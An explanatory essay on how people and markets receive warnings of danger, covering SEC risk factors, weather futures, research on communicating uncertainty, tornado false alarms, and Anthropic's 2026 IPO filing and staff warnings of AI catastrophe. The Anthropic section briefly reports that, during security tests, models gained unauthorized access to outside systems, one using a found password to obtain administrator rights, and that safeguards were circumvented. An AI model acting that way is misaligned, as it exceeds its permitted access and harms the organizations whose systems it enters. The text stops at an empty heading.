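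The documents also differ from the experiments because Bosetti and colleagues asked for private estimates that had no consequences, whereas Mathews wanted money and Blair wanted support. Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledge that Mathews may have been persuaded by Sencer's case, may not have thought it through, or may have been trying to impress the budget director. If he was trying to impress, he overstated his belief in the note, and he might have given a much more cautious estimate if a researcher had asked him for a probability that morning.

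The cases are also not a fair sample. Investigators studied the swine flu programme and the Iraq dossier because the danger turned out not to exist. They rarely study a warning that kept its caveats and led to a sensible decision, and they usually study one that officials shelved only if a disaster follows. To learn how often warnings lose their caveats inside governments, researchers would have to follow every warning that reached a ministry over several years, whatever the outcome.

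## How do investors read warnings of danger?

There is a nearly complete record of company warnings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to describe the main dangers to their business, known as risk factors, and publishes every filing. Researchers can therefore follow thousands of warnings, including those that came to nothing, and see how share prices moved. But lawyers write much of this text with judges as well as investors in mind.

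### Why companies warn about almost everything

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company is largely safe from lawsuits over a failed forecast if it labelled the forecast as one and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. A carmaker that forecasts record sales therefore has a reason to mention strikes even if its managers don't expect any, because the warning takes only a sentence and leaving it out may expose the company to a lawsuit.

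This makes many of the warnings weak evidence. If healthy companies list the possible loss of a big customer as often as failing ones, an investor learns nothing from seeing it listed. She can ignore it, just as a resident can ignore engineers who write the same letter about every dam.

Courts don't count boilerplate as meaningful caution, and a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim of this kind against Facebook. The company had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused the data of millions of them.

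The 1995 law does not protect forecasts a company makes when it first sells shares to the public. Buyers of those shares can sue over a material error or omission in the prospectus without proving intent to deceive, so the company's lawyers have even more reason to be thorough.

Legal caution doesn't necessarily make warnings empty. Nelson and Pritchard, in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), compared companies' warnings before and after 2005, when the SEC began requiring risk factors in annual reports. While the warnings were still voluntary, the companies most exposed to lawsuits listed more dangers than others did, but they also updated the wording more often and used more readable language.

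### Changes that investors noticed late

Companies usually produce a new report by editing the last one, so a changed passage often means somebody had a reason to change it. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, used this to test whether investors read these reports. They measured how closely US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 matched earlier ones. They calculated the return from buying shares in companies whose reports had changed little and betting against companies whose reports had changed a lot.

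Changes to companies' annual reports predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. Yet share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, and fell only later, when the trouble appeared in news or earnings. One of the paper's examples is Baxter, a medical company that expanded its discussion of regulators' concerns about its infusion pumps in a February 2010 report. Its shares fell sharply that spring, once the problems became news.

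Cohen and colleagues conclude that investors were not paying attention. The investment firm Alpha Architect (2016) reports that the price falls did not reverse, which suggests that the changes carried real information and didn't just cause a passing scare.

The size of the effect depends on how one measures it. The paper's best-known figure, 1.88% a month, comes from changes to the risk factors. LeCompte's *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?* gives 0.18 to 0.55% a month for changes to whole reports, or roughly 2 to 7% a year before trading costs. The effect may also have shrunk since the paper appeared, because funds can easily use a computer to compare this year's text with last year's.

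Investors missed these changes partly because annual reports had become so long. By 2014 they were more than six times as long as in 1995, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*. An investor with shares in 100 companies would have had to read thousands of pages to find the few paragraphs that mattered, and legal caution was one reason those paragraphs were hard to find.

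Investors respond more to warnings that contain specific details. Hope, Hu and Lu, in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), used software to count the names, places, dates and amounts of money in companies' risk factors. Share prices moved more around the release of filings with a higher proportion of such details, and analysts were better able to judge how risky the company was. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because companies with something important to report write more specifically. Still, it is consistent with investors distinguishing informative warnings from routine ones. An analyst can investigate a warning that one factory in Taiwan makes all of a company's chips more easily than a warning that the company depends on a few suppliers, which is true of many companies.

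### Where traders follow the science

Traders in weather futures have priced in a scientific forecast of warming that many voters still dispute. These contracts pay out according to the temperature at a named weather station. For a summer month, the exchange adds up the degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F. At $20 per degree, a month with ten days averaging 75°F and no other day above 65°F would pay $2,000. Energy companies buy such contracts to protect against unusual weather, and a trader who underestimates warming will sell the summer contracts too cheaply.

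Schlenker and Taylor, in *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate* (2021), compared the prices of these contracts for eight US cities with climate models and recorded weather. From 2001 to 2020 the prices implied a warming trend similar to the one in the models and the records. The exception was the north-east in February, when traders expected some cooling. They seem to have taken account of recent research suggesting that a disturbed polar vortex could send more cold Arctic air there, an effect the older climate models had not captured.

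Traders had a financial reason to follow the science, whether or not they cared about the climate. The contracts settle within months on a number nobody can dispute, and the same bet recurs every year, so people who ignore the science keep losing money. The bond traders who came to doubt the Reserve Bank of Australia's 2024 date had a similar incentive.

Investors do worse when the link between a forecast and a payoff is less direct. In *Climate Risks and Market Efficiency* (2019), Hong, Li and Xu ranked countries by how much their droughts were worsening. Food companies in the countries with the worst trends later had weaker profits and lower share returns. If investors had taken the droughts into account, share prices would have been lower from the start, and the later returns wouldn't have been predictable. Apparently too few investors worked out how the forecast droughts would affect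 harvests, costs and competitors, and therefore share prices.

### An AI company warns its own investors

On 26 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before it first sells shares to the US public. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, then called Facebook. An ordinary reader would need more than four hours to read Anthropic's risk factors.

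ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes one sentence from the filing in full. In it, Anthropic reports "concerns" that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop, deploy and operate it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The company adds that the danger is greatest if such systems are misused, copied, turned into weapons or left to act with a high degree of autonomy. It attributes these concerns to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers, regulators and others.

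ABC's subheading, "Anthropic says its products could pose 'existential risk to humanity,'" leaves out the condition about safeguards. It also presents concerns that various people have raised about advanced AI as a statement by the company about its own products.

Staff had been much blunter in public. Seven weeks earlier, a researcher had resigned with a warning about the AI companies' conduct, and Evan Hubinger had given his estimate of more than 10%. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, as quoted by The State of AI, a small news site. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) cites, alongside the filing, an estimate of 10 to 25% by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. She calls this his probability that AI destroys humanity, but he gave the range in a 2023 interview for the broader possibility of something going catastrophically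 wrong on the scale of civilization.

| | Filing | Hubinger | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity | Human extinction | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization |
| Probability | None | Over 10% | 10–25% |
| Time span | None | Within a decade | None |
| Condition | Inadequate safeguards, oversight and security | None | None |
| Whose view | Unnamed people inside and outside the company | His own | His own |

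In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and played the danger down. The wording supports him, because "Concerns have been raised" is true whether or not the concerns are justified, so nobody could sue over it. Lawyers had a good reason to prefer it, since an investor can hardly check a probability of extinction and SEC rules don't require one. But someone who read only the filing could not have learned that the chief executive's own estimate was in double digits.

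The sentence contains no name, date or amount, so by the standard of Hope and colleagues it is about as unspecific as a warning can be. Other parts of the filing are far more specific. Mills reports that, according to the filing, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. The company also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The "may" there isn't misleading, because the company also discloses that its safeguards have already been circumvented.

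### How the shares traded

On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had told investors to expect. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sale raised about $81 billion, the largest flotation on record, and that the shares rose on their first day while US share indexes were at seven-month lows. This demand does not by itself show that investors read a warning about the end of the world and dismissed it.

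The next two weeks make that harder to say:

| Date (2026) | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

The warning was the same on all of these dates. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that a wider sell-off in technology shares contributed to the fall, and that even at around $83 the company was worth roughly 40 times its past year's sales. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the 24 November close. The later figures come from *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, which attributes part of the volatility to how few of the company's shares were available to trade. On the first day,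 an expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) pointed to wildly different opinions about future profits.

If the chance of extinction changed the share price by a few dollars, nobody could detect it among swings like these. There is also no earlier price to compare with, because the shares had never traded publicly without the warning. Anthropic left the price range blank when it filed the document in October.

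The 17% first-day gain is also ordinary. Shares in US flotations since 1980 have risen by nearly a fifth on their first day on average, according to a long-running count by the finance professor Jay Ritter. Such a gain shows that the banks set the offer price below what buyers would pay, but it doesn't indicate how worried the buyers were.

The extinction warning wasn't news either. Amodei had given his range three years before, and in September Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had included a parody of the risk factors Semafor expected to see. An investor who had already considered the danger had no reason to change her mind in October.

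Asking investors, or the analysts who deal with them, gives better evidence than the share price. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Axios, 2026), published the same week as the staff warnings, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He said they weren't looking at whether a company might end civilization, and that the question didn't usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. Axios quoted only a handful of people, and they didn't all agree, but their answers suggest that professionals left extinction out of their calculations.

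### A loss that no investor can avoid

Hubinger's figure of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. In principle that is enough to matter. Take a share that will pay $4 next year, with payments growing by 5% a year, and suppose investors require a return of 9%. A standard formula divides the payment by the gap between the required return and the growth rate:

$4 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05) = $100

A 1% yearly chance that all payments stop permanently has much the same effect as adding one percentage point to the required return. The gap widens from 4 to 5 points, so the share is worth $80.

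The same one-fifth reduction in price applies to a supermarket chain, a house or a 30-year government bond, because none of them pays anyone after human extinction. Axios called existential risk "hard to hedge". An investor who fears it can hold assets that pay out sooner or spend more now, but switching from AI shares to railway shares doesn't protect her. Even someone who fully accepts Hubinger's estimate therefore has little reason to pay less for Anthropic than for other companies with similar prospects.

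Buying shares could slightly increase the danger if the money speeds up AI development. That is a moral reason not to buy them, and it affects the share price only if many investors act on it.

A warning can even make a frightened investor willing to pay more. Suppose she thinks a share is worth $100 if humanity survives and puts the chance of extinction at 2%, so she would pay $98. The staff warnings then persuade her that AI is more powerful than she thought, so she raises her estimate of the chance of extinction to 10% and of the share's value if humanity survives to $115. She would now pay 90% of $115, or $103.50. Some of the people Axios interviewed reasoned similarly, saying that dangerous AI would force companies and governments to spend more on AI to defend themselves.

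This reasoning doesn't extend to smaller disasters. If an AI system shuts down a power grid, other companies' shares still pay, so an investor can protect herself by owning those instead. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, told Axios that he worried far less about extinction than about operational or security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after a faulty software update. Another investor, Paul Kedrosky, said some of his peers feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company.

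Even then, share prices reflect only part of the harm, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and bankrupted a company worth $1.5 trillion, the other $3.5 trillion would fall on people who may never have owned a share. Insurance might not cover their losses, since Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to pay for an AI catastrophe. The bondholders in the town below the dam were similarly protected, though by a government guarantee rather than limited liability.

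### What interest rates might show

Since extinction would hit all assets, some economists have looked for signs of it in the one price that affects all of them, the interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the choice between spending now and saving. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more to attract money, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises. A standard version of the relationship is:

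real rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *γ* × growth in consumption

Here *γ* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and *γ* at 1, the real rate is 3%. If AI raises growth to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but people expect a 10% chance of extinction every year, the rate rises to 13%.

Share prices are a poorer guide than real interest rates to whether investors expect transformative AI, because faster growth raises share prices by raising profits but lowers them by raising the return that investors demand. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. AI's rapid progress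 since then has made the second explanation more plausible, though explosive growth has not arrived.

The method can detect large expectations but not small ones. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise the real rate in the example from 3% to 4%, but between late 2021 and late 2023 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose by more than two points, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. So interest rates are some evidence that investors as a group don't expect doom or explosive growth soon, but they don't show whether investors agree with Hubinger.

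People may also not behave as the theory assumes. Someone who fears the end of the world may keep saving because she will need the money if it doesn't come. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can mean things that don't exist yet as well as more of what people already buy. If AI leads to a treatment for ageing, people might save more now to afford it, even though they expect to be rich.

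*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) predicts an even larger rise in rates. In its model, people who are wealthier when transformative AI arrives control more of the automated labour. Competition for wealth beforehand pushes one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. The absence of such high rates could mean that investors don't expect the technology soon, or that they don't think wealth will be shared out in this way.

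Changes in rates are also hard to interpret. Long-term US bond yields mostly fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. The theory implies that the releases made investors less hopeful about growth, less afraid of extinction, or both. But there were so few releases that it seems at least as likely that other news moved yields.

A trader who correctly bets on a hot July through weather futures collects in August. A bet on human extinction pays off only if other people become frightened while there is still time to spend the money, so traders have much less incentive to correct investors who underestimate that risk.

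### The Citrini scenario

Investors can react quickly when a warning concerns profits. On Sunday, 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI has replaced large numbers of office workers. Those workers then cut their spending, which pushes companies to save money by buying more AI. Unemployment has passed 10% and the S&P 500 index of large US companies has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini writes near the start that the piece is "a scenario, not a prediction", and gives no probability.

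The next day the S&P 500 fell by about 1% and the Dow Jones index by about 1.7%. Several companies that the scenario named as victims, including American Express and the delivery service DoorDash, fell much more. Many news reports blamed the memo.

Investors could have caused a fall of this size without mistaking the scenario for a forecast. If they raised the probability of a 38% crash by 3 percentage points, their expected loss would rise by a little over 1 percentage point. Someone could understand that the story was labelled a scenario, find it slightly more plausible than before, and sell. Others may have sold because they expected less careful readers to sell, and the fall in share prices is consistent with either motive.

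The memo contained no new data, and economists had been discussing AI and unemployment for years, so in theory it shouldn't have moved prices. It may have moved them the way details in risk factors do, by naming companies and giving figures for what would happen to them. But investors also had other news to react to. President Trump had announced new tariffs that weekend after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones, and on Monday IBM's shares dropped 13% after Anthropic promoted a tool for modernizing the old software that IBM's customers rely on. The tariffs could explain much of the fall in the indexes, but they are less likely to explain why investors singled out a food-delivery app.

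## Does admitting uncertainty, or being wrong, cost the speaker trust?

The Reserve Bank of Australia's board left much of its uncertainty out of its guidance on interest rates because it feared that more detail would make its message less clear. Scientists and officials often also fear that people will trust them less if they admit what they don't know. But in experiments, a speaker who gives a range of numbers around a figure usually loses almost no trust. Vague hedges and weak evidence reduce trust more, as does open disagreement among experts in many experiments.

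### A range or a vague hedge

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

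The table pools the four online experiments and gives each effect, in standard deviations, relative to people who saw no hedge. If a hedge had no effect, 50% of those who saw it would trust the number less than the typical person who saw no hedge. A fall of 0.15 raises that share to about 56%, and a fall of 0.55 raises it to about 71%.

| | Range of numbers | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
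| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range has no detectable effect on trust in the source. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the number less isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who took 1,484,000 for an exact count should trust it less after seeing the range.

Small differences in format affected trust. In the third experiment, a mock news story said that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the figure did not reliably lower trust in it, even though the range was wide. Giving the same range without the central figure, or writing "±99,000", lowered trust by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Adding the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but it also did not make the figure seem less certain to readers.

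The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment rising to 3.9%, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Those whose version added "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. These readers already thought well of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7, so the result is weak evidence of how a hostile audience would react.

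In an earlier experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less, but a hedge affected their trust about as much as it affected other people's. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, looked instead at whether the evidence fitted what people already believed. They expected hedges to lower trust among people whose beliefs the evidence supported and to raise it among those whose beliefs it contradicted. These opposite effects could cancel out, leaving an average close to zero.

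In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no reliable effect on trust in its source. Saying only that there was some uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12.

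Kerr and colleagues then tested a forecast. They showed 2,309 people in the UK either the average number of COVID-19 deaths a day over the past week, 555, or the number expected for the coming week, 591. Adding a range, which for the forecast ran from 371 to 1,081, didn't lower trust in either case. However, the range also didn't make people think the figures were more uncertain. Many had probably skimmed over it, which would explain why it didn't lower their trust. People did notice the vague sentence, and it lowered their trust in the number but not in its source.

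### Weak evidence, disagreement and ignorance

A speaker may also have to admit that the evidence is poor, that other experts disagree, or that some things are unknowable. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 people by the kind of uncertainty communicated. They concluded that reporting disagreement among experts accounted for most of the negative effects and had no positive ones, while giving ranges or probabilities had no negative effects.

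The review's own table suggests that both claims are slightly too strong. It lists experiments by Johnson and Slovic in which giving a range made a source seem more trustworthy but less expert, and an experiment by another team in which disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. The harm from disagreement also varies by topic. In Gustafson and Rice (2019), *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, disagreement did some harm to messages about climate change, but none to messages about food labelling or dangerous machinery.

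In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) pooled effect sizes from 71 studies, with 62,895 participants in total, instead of counting positive and negative effects. The effects below are again in standard deviations, and "attitudes" covers both agreement with the message and support for what it favours.

| Kind of uncertainty | Credibility | Attitudes |
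|---|---|---|
| Ranges and margins of error | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| Gaps and limits in knowledge | +0.09 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Disagreement | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 |

By this measure, all three kinds have small effects, and disagreement isn't clearly the worst. This conflicts with the earlier review partly because the two classify statements differently. Guo and colleagues count a sentence like "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as a margin of error, while Gustafson and Rice count it as a gap in knowledge. The −0.15 for ranges also comes from only three studies.

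Admitting that evidence is weak more clearly lowers trust. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, ran three experiments with 6,489 people in the UK. Participants read an estimate of the share of people testing positive for COVID-19 who would die, and some also read a label describing the quality of the evidence. Labelling the evidence as low or uncertain quality lowered trust in the figure and made people less likely to use it in decisions. Labelling it as high quality made no difference.

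People apparently assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. Honestly labeling the quality of every finding therefore lowers trust in the weak ones without raising it in the strong ones. That loss of trust is appropriate, since the dam engineers wrote "low confidence" so that the council would rely less on their 10% estimate. But a rival firm that gave the same estimate without mentioning that it had inspected the dam only once would seem more reliable than it was.

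Disagreement among experts is also a legitimate reason to believe a claim less, because it shows that some informed people think the claim is wrong. How much less depends on how many experts disagree. Coverage that gives both sides equal space can hide that number, as it did with the MMR vaccine. Emphasizing agreement can backfire, though. In an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen that Gustafson and Rice review, reports of greater agreement among experts raised support for environmental policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion.

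Lauren Howe and colleagues gave a national sample of 1,174 Americans a forecast of sea-level rise. Adding both a best and a worst case to the most likely figure raised trust in the scientists and acceptance of the forecast, but adding only a worst case did not. Half of the participants also read that storm surge could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways" (Stanford University, 2019). According to *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, this warning undermined the benefit of giving both cases. One reason may be that readers took the two cases as the limits of the danger, and then learned that the scientists didn't know those limits.

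Admitting uncertainty doesn't always reduce trust. Residents of the San Francisco Bay Area trusted scientists more when an earthquake risk estimate came with an explanation of its limitations. Most Californians probably already know that nobody can predict earthquakes, so they may have taken the explanation as a sign of honesty rather than incompetence.

### When the forecast changes

Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. According to Kerr and colleagues, people in one experiment who saw a forecast of deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. This conflicts with Kerr and colleagues' own result, but they asked Britons about the people who had produced a particular figure, while Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in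 general, in a country whose politicians were arguing over the models.

Kreps and Kriner also found that playing down uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but when projections were later reversed, the gain could shrink and trust in science could fall. Criticism from Democratic politicians undermined trust more than criticism from Republicans, perhaps because people expected Democrats to defend the scientists and so found their criticism more informative.

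Admitting uncertainty early can reduce the trust lost when a claim turns out to be wrong. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which a government representative announced how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, and the vaccine then turned out to work less well than announced. Trust generally fell, but less among people whose first message had admitted uncertainty, and the admission had not lowered trust at the start.

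A forecaster who predicts 100,000 deaths and later raises the figure to 150,000 has to explain a mistake. If she had first said 60,000 to 200,000, she could present the new figure as a refinement. But people may rely less on her forecast if the range is so wide that nothing could prove her wrong. In a study of advice on matters such as the calories in food, people relied more on narrow ranges than on wide ones or single figures.

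Revising one's own advice may also damage trust less than a public dispute does. Gretton and Mastroianni report a study of conflicting messages about red meat and cancer, in which trust in scientists fell further when researchers disagreed or findings conflicted than when a single source changed its guidance.

### Candour about a vaccine's drawbacks

A warning about a vaccine's side effects may lead people to refuse it, so health officials have a reason to leave out drawbacks. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested the effects of disclosing them in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, they ran preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine,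 while others read specific information about either its advantages or its drawbacks.

Learning about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to have it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

It makes sense for candour about a vaccine's drawbacks to lower acceptance and raise trust at the same time. A drawback is a reason to refuse the vaccine, and someone in little danger from the disease may be right to refuse it. But officials who volunteer the drawbacks show that they wouldn't praise just any vaccine, which gives people a reason to believe them when they say the next one has no drawbacks.

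Whether candour is worth the lost uptake depends on how long the extra trust lasts. Suppose candour reduces uptake by 5 percentage points in a campaign for a million people, so that 50,000 fewer accept the vaccine. If the extra trust raised uptake by 2 points in each later campaign of the same size and importance, officials would need three later campaigns to come out ahead. The experiments measured answers soon after people read a message, so they can't show whether trust lasts that long. If the drawbacks will become public anyway, officials can only choose the timing. Even then, the damage may be limited. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* found that the AstraZeneca controversy contributed relatively little to hesitancy in 28 European countries.

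Candour seems to build trust most among people who are not already convinced. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarizes a British trial from April 2021 that compared a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines with a balanced account of the evidence. The balanced version seemed no less trustworthy to participants overall, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second study, about nuclear power, had similar results.

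*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt that key information was missing, but 91% complained that the communication was incomprehensible. People aren't always good judges of why they doubt something, but these answers suggest that adding caveats won't help if it makes a message harder to follow.

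### False alarms

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the area and period the warning covers. Forecasters worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which each false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next warning. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for this effect because sheltering doesn't stop a tornado, so when none appears, nobody can say that the warning prevented it.

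In a 2009 paper, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more. This is the strongest evidence that false alarms have a large effect on casualties. The study adjusted for other differences between places and storms, but places with many false alarms may also have tornadoes that are harder to predict.

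Surveys that asked people how they respond to warnings give conflicting results on the effect of false alarms. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and reported in 2019 that the share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people would take shelter. In both studies, people's impressions of how often warnings were false had no clear relation to the actual rate. False alarms seem unlikely to erode trust much among people who don't know how many there have been, though those people might still get into the habit of ignoring sirens.

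Evacuating for a hurricane is more expensive than going down to a basement, but Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that a false alarm had little influence on whether people on the South Carolina coast left when another hurricane threatened. In 1996, officials ordered them to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha, which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast less than two months later.

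Even a real cry wolf effect may be partly sensible. A family that has been through many false alarms has learned something about how often warnings come true locally, and should lower its estimate of the danger. It may still be wrong to ignore the next warning, because avoiding even a small chance of death is worth 20 minutes in a basement.

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. For a 2015 paper, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide, over a series of simulated winter nights, whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it raised a false alarm. People followed the advice less when false alarms were more common, but a modest reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability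 of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. Their 2012 paper had found that giving probabilities also reduced the effect of forecast errors on trust.

Stating a probability should reduce the loss of trust after a false alarm, because it changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose an agency warns of a flood in five successive years and none comes. If it said each time that a flood was coming, it was wrong five times. If it correctly gave a 10% chance each time, there was a 59% chance of seeing no flood in those five years. A resident who at first thought the true yearly chance was equally likely to be 10% or 1% should still think there is a 38% chance that the agency's figure is right.

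### Events with no track record

None of these experiments concerned a catastrophe that has never happened. Most of the findings concern familiar quantities such as unemployment, or dangers people have seen before. Kerr and colleagues used a forecast for one week ahead. Howe and colleagues used a much longer-range forecast, but it was for a rise in sea level that is already under way.

The result about ranges seems the most likely to hold in other settings, because it held for several topics, for present and future figures, and for narrow and wide ranges. But even the widest of those ranges rested on data. An honest estimate of the chance of an unprecedented disaster may run from under 1% to over 50%. The evidence may be weak, experts may openly disagree, and some of the danger may be impossible to quantify. Such an estimate would combine the kinds of uncertainty that reduced trust the most,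 which the experiments mostly tested one at a time.

An experiment in Spain, which Gretton and Mastroianni describe, came closer to this situation. People read a message about an invented outbreak of a new influenza virus, H7N3, and a vaccine for it, supposedly from the director of the Ministry of Health. They trusted the ministry less when the message was uncertain than when it was confident. Explaining that nobody has perfect knowledge of a health risk did not remove the loss. Batteux's result suggests that the confident version might have lost the ministry more trust if the virus had behaved unexpectedly, but the experiment didn't test that.

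Warnings of unprecedented disasters are also harder to judge from experience. People on the Great Plains may hear several tornado warnings a year and see which ones come true, but someone warning of a disaster that has never happened may repeat an uncertain estimate for decades with nothing to check it against. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeatedly admitting uncertainty erodes or builds trust.

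## How have warnings of AI catastrophe been received?

In September 2026 an estimate of this kind reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and gave his reasons on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote later in the thread, "by the end of the decade." He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press told him privately that they were afraid.

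Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Common Dreams also quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low".

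Coxon reported what other people believed and gave no probability, and "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 50% one. Hubinger gave his own estimate, with a lower limit but no upper one. Coxon's period ended around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. That chance would be lower if the danger comes mainly from later systems, as Hubinger's remark about present models implies. As GDN Online points out, Hubinger did not explain how AI might kill everyone.

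### What the headlines changed

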